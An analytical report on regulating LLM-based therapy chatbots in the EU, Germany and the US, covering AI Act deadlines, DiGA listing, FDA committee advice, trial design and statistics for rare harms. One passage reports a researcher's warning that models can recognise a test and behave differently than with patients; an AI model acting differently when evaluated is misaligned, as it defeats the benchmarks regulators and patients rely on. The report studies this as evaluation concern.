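None of these duties applied to medical devices in December 2026, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, had postponed them. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the changes to the Act to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up supervision and assessment. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, tools that reach the market before the deadline may also benefit from a grace period, whose scope the new law clarifies. One general duty should already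 apply, as the Act has required chatbots since August 2026 to make clear that they are not human unless this is obvious.

The Omnibus text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the AI requirements within the existing device procedure. The notified body that assesses a therapy tool under the MDR will check the AI requirements at the same time, and it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already provides equal protection, so that makers don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

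The provision on suppliers may be the most useful for this field. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its AI model to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide, so that the maker can meet its obligations. At present, a small company may build its tool on a foundation model whose training and weaknesses it knows little about. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models. It is unclear how much a start-up could get from a much larger supplier in such a negotiation.

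Medical devices might still avoid most of these duties, because the Commission's proposed revision of the MDR would move them to a part of the AI Act's list where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a statement by the German association of testing companies, warned in September that the whole sector could be removed in this way. In early December the association criticised the European Parliament's health committee for supporting exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, but others can verify what the proposal would do. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), a Spanish news report.

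Since 1 February 2026, makers in Germany must include information on compliance with the AI Act in their DiGA applications where the Act applies, under the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026). The ministry did not intend this as a new safety check by BfArM. In the notes to its draft, the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2025), it explained that BfArM will still presume safety from the CE mark, that the maker only has to make a statement, and that duties count only once they apply under EU law. A maker applying in December 2026 can therefore leave out the high-risk duties altogether.

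### Harms particular to LLM therapy tools

Scripted programmes can also fail patients, but generated conversation adds new ways to do harm and makes some of the old ones harder to predict. Six harms matter most here:

- Missed suicidal crisis: a patient hints at suicide, and the tool carries on with the exercise.
- Agreement with delusions: a patient believes that the neighbours send messages through the radio, and the tool asks what the messages say.
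- Harmful advice: the tool tells a patient to stop taking an antidepressant at once, or suggests a diet to someone with an eating disorder.
- Dependence: a patient turns to the tool many times a day and withdraws from other people.
- Stigma: the tool treats people with certain diagnoses as dangerous or unreliable.
- Delay of proper care: a patient feels supported enough to put off seeing a doctor about a condition that the tool can't treat.

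The FDA's advisory committee had similar concerns, including missed therapeutic cues, worsening symptoms and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot that seems human. It also wanted a clinician to examine patients before prescribing one, because substance use or a metabolic disorder can cause psychiatric symptoms. A chatbot that relies on what patients tell it could easily miss these causes.

In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*, Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues (2025) tested both general models and chatbots sold for therapy. To measure stigma, they gave general models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and, for comparison, people with only everyday troubles. They then asked questions such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The models showed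 more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression.

The same researchers also tested how chatbots respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one message, a user who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres, and some chatbots supplied the information. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93 per cent of the time, and the commercial therapy bots less than 60 per cent. The general-purpose models dated from 2024 or earlier, so these results don't show how often the models of late 2026 fail. The therapy bots' result is more worrying for a reimbursement scheme, because it suggests that building a product for therapy doesn't by itself make it safer. However, those bots had not been through a medical device review, and a notified body might have rejected them.

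A chatbot built for therapy did better under close supervision. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either the chatbot, Therabot, or a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations of the 106 people in the Therabot group and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At the same rate, 10,000 users would need about 1,400 safety interventions and 1,200 corrections. The trial therefore tested the chatbot together with staff supervision, and its safety record would not apply if the maker later sold the tool without that supervision.

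Dependence is harder to measure because it develops over time. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT, a general assistant, for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. They were also not patients in treatment, and a therapy tool with a fixed course and an end date might have a different effect.

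### Which check would catch which harm

| Harm | Check most likely to catch it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missed suicidal crisis | The maker's detection tests, reviewed by the notified body | No minimum detection rate; BfArM doesn't normally see the rate |
| Agreement with delusions | The maker's risk analysis, if it covers patients whom the intended purpose excludes | Trials usually leave out people with psychosis; no standard test |
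| Harmful advice | Safety tests before the CE mark; the DiGA rule on medical content | The maker confirms the content before the tool has generated it |
| Dependence | The maker's risk analysis, if it includes dependence | Data on use can make dependence look like success |
| Stigma | The AI Act's duties on data and bias | They don't apply to devices until August 2028, if at all |
| Delay of proper care | Statements about who should not use the tool; examination by the prescribing doctor | BfArM doesn't check whether patients later seek the care they need |

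Dependence is probably the weakest entry. Makers of permanently listed DiGA must report how many patients use the app for the whole prescribed period, and this number appears under the heading "success of use". That is reasonable for a course of exercises, which many people abandon, but for a chatbot the number also includes patients who can no longer do without it. Makers must also report weekly minutes of use, which might reveal very heavy users, but nobody has set a level at which use becomes a warning sign.

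The rule on medical content assumes that the content exists when the maker applies. When a model generates the replies during use, the maker can check only the model's instructions and source texts against clinical guidelines. The model can still give harmful advice by misapplying a correct guideline to a particular patient.

### Who would see 20 missed patients?

Suppose 10,000 people use a listed tool and 200 of them (2 per cent) disclose suicidal thoughts to it. If the tool detects 90 per cent of these people, it alerts someone about 180 and misses 20. Most of the 20 will probably survive, since suicidal thoughts are far more common than suicide. The example leaves out people who have such thoughts but never mention them to the tool.

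A trial would probably not show the problem clearly. Among 200 participants using the tool, about four would disclose suicidal thoughts, and the tool would have about a two in three chance (0.9⁴) of detecting all four. The maker could therefore complete its study without a miss and reasonably say that the tool had performed safely.

If the tool also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the other 9,800 users, it produces 490 false alerts and 180 correct ones, so only about one alert in four concerns someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. A more sensitive setting might cut the number of missed patients from 20 to 10, but it would usually add false alarms. Staff who receive too many may begin to respond slowly, and some patients the tool detects would then not get help in time.

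The notified body is the organisation most likely to see the 90 per cent test result, because the maker should have put it in the technical file. But the result wouldn't identify the 20 people, and even the maker wouldn't know who they were, because the tool didn't flag them. To find them, trained staff would have to read conversations the tool hadn't flagged, and a random sample of 500 users would contain about one of the 20.

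BfArM could learn of individual cases because it also receives incident reports. The maker must report a suicide attempt by a patient whose disclosure the tool missed if it learns of the attempt and attributes it to a failure of the device. The maker might argue that the device had not failed, because it had accepted in the technical file that the tool would miss one disclosure in ten. BfArM also couldn't tell from a single report whether the tool had missed 20 patients or 200. The data that makers must send BfArM about permanently listed apps include nothing on crises or missed detections. Insurers and prescribing doctors don't receive the detection rate through the DiGA scheme either.

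From August 2028, the AI Act should make some of this visible by requiring the instructions for use to state the tool's accuracy. How much this reveals will depend largely on which measure the maker chooses. In this example, a tool that never raised an alarm would classify 9,800 of the 10,000 users correctly, an accuracy of 98 per cent, while missing all 200 who had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

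## What a trial must show

The third premise is that a good trial result reflects what the tool does for patients. This is hard to ensure for depression. People who talk to a therapy chatbot for two months may feel better because of the therapy in the conversations, because something answered them every evening, or because they started at a low point and low points often pass. Only a comparison group can separate these explanations, and German and American regulators have different expectations for that group.

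### What the German ordinance requires

The DiGA ordinance requires a quantitative comparative study showing that patients do better with the app than without it. The maker can compare the app with treatment that involves no DiGA, with no treatment, or with a comparable DiGA that already has a permanent listing. The comparison must reflect ordinary care.

The ordinance doesn't require a randomised trial. A maker may submit a retrospective study, which uses records of past patients, and may compare the same patients before and after use. Only class IIb apps need a prospective comparison, planned before the data are collected. For depression, a before-and-after comparison would prove very little, since many patients improve anyway. Makers of mental health apps have generally run randomised trials.

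The study should take place in Germany, or the maker must show that the results apply to German care. Showing this matters more for an LLM therapy tool than for a translated course of lessons, because a model that detects despair in American English may miss it in a German teenager's slang. The maker must also enter the study in a public register and publish the full results within twelve months of its end, which makes a failed trial harder to hide.

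### What the FDA expects

The FDA has a regulation for computerised behavioural therapy devices, the category that began with reSET. In the slide set *FDA Perspective*, agency official Scott (2025) lists six products under this regulation, including Somryst for chronic insomnia, Daylight for generalised anxiety and Rejoyn for depression in people who take an antidepressant. Makers must supply clinical performance data because, according to Scott, ineffective treatment can let a patient's condition get worse. American law therefore treats proof of benefit partly as a safety measure.

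The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) describes what the agency usually expects of a trial. The maker fixes the outcome measures and statistical analysis before the trial starts, and has a plan for monitoring participants' safety. Because people in behavioural studies respond strongly to placebos, trials typically assign participants at random to the device or to a sham or active control. Apart from the therapeutic element, the control should match the device in everything, including how long people spend on it and how it feels to use. The FDA also wants makers to test beforehand whether the blinding works.

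A sham version of a scripted programme is fairly easy to build. It can keep the screens, quizzes and reminders but replace the CBT lessons with general facts about health. A sham chatbot is much harder to build because nobody knows which part of the conversation helps patients. If the sham chats about films, participants will soon guess that they are not getting the real treatment. If it responds kindly and asks good questions, it may already deliver a good part of the treatment, and a helpful tool could fail to outperform it.

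The right comparison also depends on who will use the results. A psychologist may want to know whether the CBT techniques add anything to friendly conversation, while an insurer wants to know whether patients do better with the tool than without it, whatever the reason. Without the tool, a growing number of patients would talk to a free general-purpose AI assistant. A trial comparing the tool with such an assistant would probably be the most informative one for an insurer, but neither country requires it.

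### How good the DiGA trials are

Trials of mental health DiGA have mostly compared the app with a waiting list or usual care. In a 2022 review, Kolominsky-Rabas and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high in the studies behind the first permanently listed DiGA. Participants in such trials know whether they received the app, and they usually rate their own symptoms. They may want to report progress after working through twelve lessons, or may report disappointment if they wanted the app and were told to wait.

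The measured benefit varies widely between trials. Researchers express it as an effect size, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In one trial of deprexis, a scripted programme for depression, Klein and colleagues assigned about 1,000 people to usual care alone or usual care plus the programme, and found an effect of about 0.4. Lorenz and colleagues compared somnio, a programme for insomnia, with a waiting list among 56 people and found an effect of about 1.8. Both programmes became DiGA. Insomnia may respond better to this kind of treatment, but small trials against waiting lists also tend to produce large effects, so a reader of the directory could easily be misled into thinking somnio is four times as good as deprexis.

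American reviewers face the same problem. At the FDA committee's meeting in November 2025, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers, reported that self-guided tools work for untreated people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard, was concerned that many of the underlying studies compared the tools with waiting lists or inactive controls. According to the FDA's minutes, Pearson accepted the point and added that the tools help most when people are getting no other care.

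Dropout can distort a trial as much as the wrong comparison does. Suppose 100 people use an app and 70 of them complete the final questionnaire, with an average improvement of 6 points. The other 30 lost interest and improved by only 1 point, but the trial has no final scores for them. The true average improvement is 4.5 points. If the control group improved by 3 points, the app's real advantage is 1.5 points, but an analysis of the completers alone would put it at 3. Statisticians can estimate the missing scores, but only by making assumptions about people they know little about. Dropout matters even more in trials of LLM therapy tools, because anyone the chatbot upset is likely to be among those who left.

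Comparing an app with a waiting list has practical value in Germany, because patients there often wait months for psychotherapy and their doctors need to know whether an app is better than waiting. Readers go too far if they conclude from such a comparison that the app's therapeutic method works, or that the app works about as well as a therapist.

### The FDA committee's hypothetical chatbot

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. The agency presented a hypothetical patient with major depression who is tearful at times because of growing stress and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a chatbot therapist, which the patient uses alone at home. The product is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine,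 asked whether a clinician was still involved, and the agency confirmed that one was.

The committee members agreed most readily about control groups. In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the neurologist Ray Dorsey argued that a waiting-list control overstates a treatment's efficacy and that nobody would accept one in a drug study. He proposed giving the control group a basic app with wellness advice and building the chatbot on top of the same app, so that participants might not know which version they had. Goodman suggested a chatbot that offers only relaxation exercises and support. Torous wanted several comparisons at once, including a mindfulness app, no treatment, and a chatbot that talks about the weather. The FDA's summary of the meeting states more mildly that waiting lists "may not be ideal".

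The committee wanted trials to measure outcomes with more than the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which patients rate nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, for a total of 0 to 27 points. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist at Mental Health America, doubted that it could show which symptoms pointed to a different diagnosis. Torous preferred measures of whether people can again do the things that matter to them. Dorsey suggested counting daily steps, which a phone can do without asking the patient anything. Omer Liran, a psychiatrist at Cedars-Sinai, wanted trials, like drug trials, to look for side effects, including psychosis linked to AI use, loss of friends and growing isolation. Liran said many studies don't look for these.

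Jackson also asked for the tool's false negative rate for adverse events, but the explanation that followed described false positives, where the tool reports a danger when there is none. A trial should count both errors. The other problem Jackson raised has no agreed solution. A generative tool may say something helpful to one participant and useless to the next, so a poor average could mean that the method fails or only that the model applied it unevenly.

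The FDA had asked about follow-up time, but its summaries of the meeting don't specify a number of weeks. Torous complained that much of the research shows people feeling better on day three after two days of use, compared with nothing, and asked for outcomes over time. Jackson also wanted makers to exclude fewer people from trials. A maker that leaves out patients with addiction or severe symptoms will reach its endpoint more easily, but doctors will then prescribe the tool to those patients.

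Dorsey recommended testing in steps, with a clinician overseeing the tool at first and independent use only later, if at all. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, described a similar sequence to the committee, in which developers first show that a chatbot can safely affect what it is meant to treat, then run controlled trials with experts checking the dialogue. If the chatbot begins to use a new therapeutic strategy, that strategy needs its own trial. This problem doesn't arise with scripted programmes because they can't depart from their scripts.

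The committee advised that monitoring after approval should mirror the evidence collected before it. Makers would track engagement, adherence and symptoms over time, and prescribers would be able to see how their patients use the product. Chevon Rariy, a physician, expected both too little and too much use to be bad for patients. Dorsey compared the problem with the antidepressant fluoxetine, saying that after a 12-week trial, one would want to be sure that patients were still getting fluoxetine.

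Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, worried that the list had grown too long for any product to satisfy. Maddox suggested that makers instead collect some of the more elaborate outcomes after approval, for example in 10 per cent of their cases each year. This would make trials affordable, but patients would use the tool before those outcomes were known.

The committee set stricter conditions for tools used with less involvement from a clinician. It would consider sale without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression only for mild cases, and it wanted evidence equivalent to that for supervised use. A tool that also made the diagnosis would need extensive randomised trials and close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses. A tool for several conditions related to sadness seemed riskiest to the committee. For patients aged 21 and under, members asked for large trials run by specialists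 in that age group. The committee only advises the FDA, and its recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

### Therabot and its waiting list

The Therabot trial is the best-known randomised test of a generative therapy chatbot. Heinz and colleagues gave 106 participants the chatbot for four weeks and kept the other 104 on a waiting list. They measured symptoms at four and eight weeks.

| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot | Waiting list |
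|---|---|---|
| Depression, 4 weeks | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Depression, 8 weeks | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Anxiety, 4 weeks | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Anxiety, 8 weeks | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The effect sizes for depression are large, between roughly 0.8 and 0.9. The difference of 3.7 points between the Therabot group and the waiting group is a better estimate of what Therabot added than the figure news reports concentrated on, a fall of about half in Therabot users' depressive symptoms. The waiting group improved too, and by week eight its gain was more than half as large as the Therabot group's. The 3.7-point difference still includes whatever people gain from attention and from the hope that a new treatment will help.

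The staff supervision described earlier further complicates the result, because a company with 50,000 users could hardly have people read every message. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built Therabot, told the FDA's committee that people monitored all messages in near real time, and that a classifier flagged possible crises and offered ways to get help. That was the responsible way to run the first trial, and it followed the order that Dorsey recommended.

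Other products don't automatically share Therabot's content either. Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and then on psychotherapy transcripts, but both attempts produced unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then wrote example dialogues based on CBT, which experts reviewed extensively. A start-up that gives a general model a page of instructions cannot use Therabot's results as evidence for its own product merely because both are generative chatbots.

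At the same meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that no high-quality evidence shows that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment, while Jacobson pointed to strong improvements in a randomised trial. Both statements can be true if "high-quality" means a trial with an active control and no staff reading the conversations. Under the German ordinance, however, a trial with Therabot's design could probably prove a positive care effect if the maker ran it in Germany or showed that the results applied there.

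A comparison with scripted software would show what the generated replies add. Campellone and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 with 160 adults, who used either a generative or a rule-based version of a mental health programme for two weeks. The trial was exploratory and focused mainly on safety and user experience. Two weeks is too short to show whether depression improves, but the design could be extended. It also avoids the problem of participants being disappointed at being put on a waiting list, because everyone gets an app.

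Evidence from ordinary care is also growing, though few of the studies are randomised. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied Limbic Care, a tool that British patients used between therapy sessions in place of worksheets. Limbic, whose staff ran the study, reports that users were more engaged and improved more, and that those who used the tool more often benefited more. But the study was observational, and patients who are already recovering have more energy for exercises, so frequent use may be a result of improvement as much as a cause. These patients also had human therapists, unlike the patient in the FDA's case.

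### A competent session and a recovered patient

Another way to test a chatbot therapist is to judge its work as a supervisor would judge a trainee's. Limbic did this in a 2026 study led by Max Rollwage and published in *Nature Medicine*. The company's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* summarises the study. Each of 227 participants had a live, unscripted therapy session with a plain language model, the same model plus Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3.

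The added software is called the "Limbic Layer". A preprint, *The Limbic Layer*, describes it as a system of machine learning models that gives a language model specialised clinical decision-making. The layer works out what a CBT therapist should do next, and the language model supplies the words. The company's telephone therapist, Unpacked, divides the work in a similar way.

Twenty-two expert clinicians then scored transcripts of the sessions without knowing who or what had conducted them. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which gives 0 to 6 points for each of eleven skills, such as setting an agenda, guiding patients to their own conclusions and assigning homework. The models with the layer scored higher than both the plain models and the human therapists. The company calls its study the first to show AI matching and exceeding the highest levels of therapeutic performance.

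This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, because the models had to hold a whole conversation with a person who could say anything. Blinding the raters also removes the most obvious source of bias for or against machines, although an experienced reader may sometimes recognise a language model by its style. The sample was small for nine groups (four models, each with and without the layer, plus the human therapists). An even split would put about 25 people in each group, which is enough to reliably detect only large differences, with an effect size of around 0.8. The pooled comparison between models with and without the layer is therefore much more reliable than any ranking of the four models.

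Language models did less well in a smaller study by Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University. The researchers had 65 students with mild to moderate psychological complaints go through full CBT sessions with a chatbot, and rated its competence with standard measures. PsyPost reports that the chatbot could conduct basic sessions but struggled to adapt to individuals. The finding fits Limbic's argument that a language model needs an added layer, but it doesn't show whether Limbic's layer is the right one.

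A therapist's competence in a session does not guarantee that the patient will recover. A therapist can set a clear agenda, ask excellent questions and assign sensible homework that the patient never does. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 36 studies, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found an average correlation of only 0.07 between human therapists' competence and their patients' outcomes. One explanation is that therapists in research trials are all well trained, so their scores differ too little for a stronger correlation to appear. Chatbots probably differ much more, and a very low score would be a good reason to keep one away from patients, but a very high score is weaker evidence that patients will recover.

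A single session also can't test most of what makes treatment succeed or fail. Over eight weeks, a chatbot has to remember that the patient's sister has died, notice that the patient has skipped the homework three times, and recognise that the patient has become quieter. A single-session trial would also miss any dependence on the chatbot, which takes longer than an hour to develop.

Limbic tried to connect competence with outcomes by analysing 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who had used its system in real life. The newsletter Therapist Brief reports that users improved more where the layer had been more active in the conversation. It also notes that the lead researchers are mainly affiliated with Limbic. Users were not randomly assigned to more or less of the layer. A patient who describes a problem in detail gives the software more to work with, and may also recover sooner with any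 therapist. To test whether the layer itself helps, the company could randomly switch it off for some consenting patients, with the safety checks left on, and compare the two groups' symptoms after two months.

Arean suggested to the FDA's committee that chatbots be treated somewhat like clinicians who need credentials. Examiners would assess their competence by reviewing transcripts or simulated sessions, and surveillance would continue during use. But a newly licensed therapist has also spent years with patients under supervision, and colleagues and licensing boards can intervene later. Software would need substitutes for those safeguards as well as a competence test.

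### The FDA's 2026 proposal on risk and evidence

In August 2026 the FDA included a similar idea in its discussion paper on generative devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) calls the proposal a competency-based approach. It follows how doctors are trained and licensed, with exams, supervised practice and reassessment during their careers. The discussion paper contains 26 questions, and the FDA's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence makers should submit.

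The FDA starts by placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, to telling the user what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces the agency's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, but advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides text.

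An LLM therapy tool moves around this grid during a conversation. It may begin with a breathing exercise, where a mistake would do little harm, and ten minutes later have to determine whether a patient needs help that night. The FDA would therefore assess the courses a conversation could realistically take. A directive answer would still count as directive if it included "talk to your doctor". Functions that patients use directly may rank higher on the consequences axis, because patients often can't check the output. The agency would also count excessive caution as a harm, so a tool couldn't pass by referring every sad user to hospital.

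The next step is benchmarking, which means running the device through many standard tests without patients. The tests use the finished product, with all its instructions and filters, because the foundation model alone may behave differently. The FDA suggests ten areas to test, from which a maker would choose according to the product's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended purpose, expressing uncertainty, gathering information, communicating clearly, and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. The list also includes performance for different groups of patients and dosage calculations, which most therapy tools could skip.

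One useful benchmark for a therapy tool would present conversations in which suicidal thoughts surface gradually and score the tool on how soon it responds. Independent experts would have to agree on the right moment. Researchers from MIT told the committee in 2025 that they use simulated patients for such tests, which avoids exposing real people to a bad reply. Joyce Ho, a computer scientist at Emory University, supported the method as a complement to clinical evidence, not a replacement. Ho warned that today's models can in some sense recognise a test, and may then behave differently than they would with patients.

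After benchmarking comes clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods in rising order of rigour. They suit a therapy chatbot unequally.

| Method | How it could work for a depression tool | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The tool answers stored messages from real patients | How those patients would have reacted to its answers |
| Shadow deployment | The tool drafts replies during human therapy, and nobody sees them | Where the conversation would have gone |
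| Standardised patients | Trained actors hold sessions with the tool | Whether anyone recovers |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the tool handled real cases | Whether good handling led to recovery |
| Prospective study | Patients use the tool and researchers follow them, sometimes in a randomised trial | Harms too rare for the sample |

Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment work well for software that reads X-rays, because the X-ray stays the same whatever the software concludes. In therapy, each reply changes the conversation, so once the tool says something the human therapist did not, the rest of the recorded session no longer fits. Limbic's blinded ratings come closest to clinician adjudication combined with live conversations.

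The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study, but a tool that treats depression should. No other method on the list measures whether depressed people get better, which is what the maker claims and what the insurer pays for. It is less clear whether the agency would require such a study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes.

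In *Regulating a Moving Target*, an article on a law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) argues that a maker has to set the criteria for passing in advance, but the FDA doesn't explain how to derive them for a product whose answers vary. The comparisons the agency is considering include a panel of qualified clinicians and the median clinician in practice. The median clinician seems a reasonable standard for routine exercises. In a suicidal crisis, it is a weak standard if a company can afford to build something better, and many patients would presumably want the panel.

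Under the proposal, the maker would also monitor the device during use by repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real conversations and watching for declining performance. The FDA asks whether strong monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale. Innolitics, which is paid to help get such devices to market, argues for this trade-off. A trial tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered similar flexibility for other devices but has been reluctant to grant it in practice.

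Approving a tool before the evidence is complete makes sense only when the remaining uncertainty can be resolved at little risk to patients. Data from paying patients can safely show whether the benefit lasts six months or twelve, for example. But if the tool fails to notice suicidal patients, monitoring would reveal this only after it had missed some.

### How many patients does it take to exclude a rare harm?

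If none of the *n* people who use a tool in a trial suffers a certain harm, such as a psychotic episode, the true risk could be zero, or the users could have escaped the harm by chance. The trial can reasonably exclude only risks above approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If each user has a risk *p*, the chance that all *n* escape the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a trial excludes any risk that would have made this chance less than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

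For a harm that none of the 106 users in the Therabot group suffered, the trial excludes only risks above 3/106, or 2.8 per cent. A tool that triggered psychosis in 2 per cent of users would have a fair chance of causing no cases in a trial of that size, but would cause about 200 among 10,000 users. To exclude a risk above 1 in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 users and no cases among them.

| Users without a single case | Highest risk still plausible |
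|---|---|
| 50 | about 6 per cent |
| 106 | 2.8 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

These figures are the best case because they assume that the researchers would have noticed every event. If the researchers had lost contact with a quarter of the 106 users before the end of the trial, the limit would rise to almost 4 per cent, and it would be higher still if users who were harmed were more likely to lose contact. The limit also applies only to people like those in the trial, under the trial's conditions. A study that excludes people with a history of psychosis provides almost no evidence about their risk, however many other people it includes.

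The relevant number is even smaller for missed crises, because a trial can test detection only in people who disclose suicidal thoughts. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of users did so, or four people in a group of 200. Even if the tool detects all four, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53 per cent by the exact calculation (the shortcut is too rough for such small numbers). To show that the tool misses fewer than one in ten, researchers would need about 30 disclosures without a miss, and therefore around 1,500 users. They would need fewer users if they recruited people at high risk, with staff standing by, but makers usually exclude these people.

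Simulated patients are a cheap way to increase the number of crises tested. A maker can run 3,000 simulated crises in a day, and if the tool handles all of them correctly, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent for its failure rate. That limit applies only to simulated patients, who express despair in the ways their programmers thought of. The method is still worth using because a tool that fails with simulated patients should not be used with real ones.

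Harms that also occur without the tool need a different calculation, because a few cases don't show that the tool caused them. Some depressed people get much worse during any eight weeks. If this happens to 1 per cent of people in usual care and the tool doubles the rate to 2 per cent, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Torous told the FDA's committee that regulators should assume the worst case, a death after wrong information, until a chatbot is shown not to lead to one. Taken literally, this would require far larger trials than any therapy app has undergone.

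Few start-ups could pay for a trial with several thousand participants before they have any income. The cheapest way for them to reach that number is to study patients whose insurers pay for the tool while the evidence is still incomplete.

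## Provisional listing in Germany, France and England

A provisional listing lets the maker of a health app charge insurers for it while running the study meant to prove its benefit. The maker of an LLM therapy tool would therefore have income during the trial and could, in principle, learn from far more patients than the 100 or 200 in a typical study.

To get a permanent listing, which has no end date, the maker needs the finished proof. Patients would hardly notice the difference between a provisional and a permanent listing, since the prescription, activation code and app are the same.

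While an app is provisionally listed, its maker normally runs a research trial alongside the paid use. The listing is easy to confuse with the trial because the German word for the period, *Erprobung*, means testing. In a trial, researchers select the participants, obtain their consent, usually assign them to groups at random and follow them to the end. A woman whose family doctor prescribes the app need not be in the trial. If she isn't, nobody assigns her to a group, and the researchers may never know if she gives up after a month.

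### The German procedure

An application for a provisional listing must meet the same requirements on data protection, security and quality as one for a permanent listing. Instead of proof of benefit, the maker submits preliminary data and a plan for obtaining that proof. The data, often from a small pilot study, must make it plausible that the app improves care. The plan sets out who will take part in the main study, what the app will be compared with and which outcome will be used to judge benefit. A scientific institution independent of the maker must write the plan.

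BfArM can list the app for up to twelve months. By the end of that period, the maker must submit its results. If the results fall short but suggest that later proof is likely, BfArM can add up to twelve more months. It then lists the app permanently, lists it with a narrower scope (for one of two diagnoses, say) or deletes it. The maker of a deleted app can't get a second provisional listing, but it can apply for a permanent one after a year if it has new evidence.

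In 2019 the German government gave three reasons why health apps would need weaker evidence than new drugs, which the insurers' association quotes in its report on 2024 (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2025): the practical value of collecting health data, the low risk of the apps and their comparatively low cost. The claim of low risk would be doubtful for an LLM therapy tool, even one in class IIa, the highest class that can be listed provisionally. Makers' prices have since weakened the argument about cost.

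### What happened to the first 74 apps

By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps, according to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026). Only 14 had proof of benefit when BfArM listed them.

| Status on 31 December 2025 | All apps | Mental health | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Provisional, then permanent | 34 | 18 | 16 |
| Provisional, then deleted | 16 | 3 | 13 |
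| Still provisional | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 74 | 35 | 39 |

The insurers' mental health group is slightly larger than BfArM's psyche category. It also contains HelloBetter's programmes for stress and for people with diabetes.

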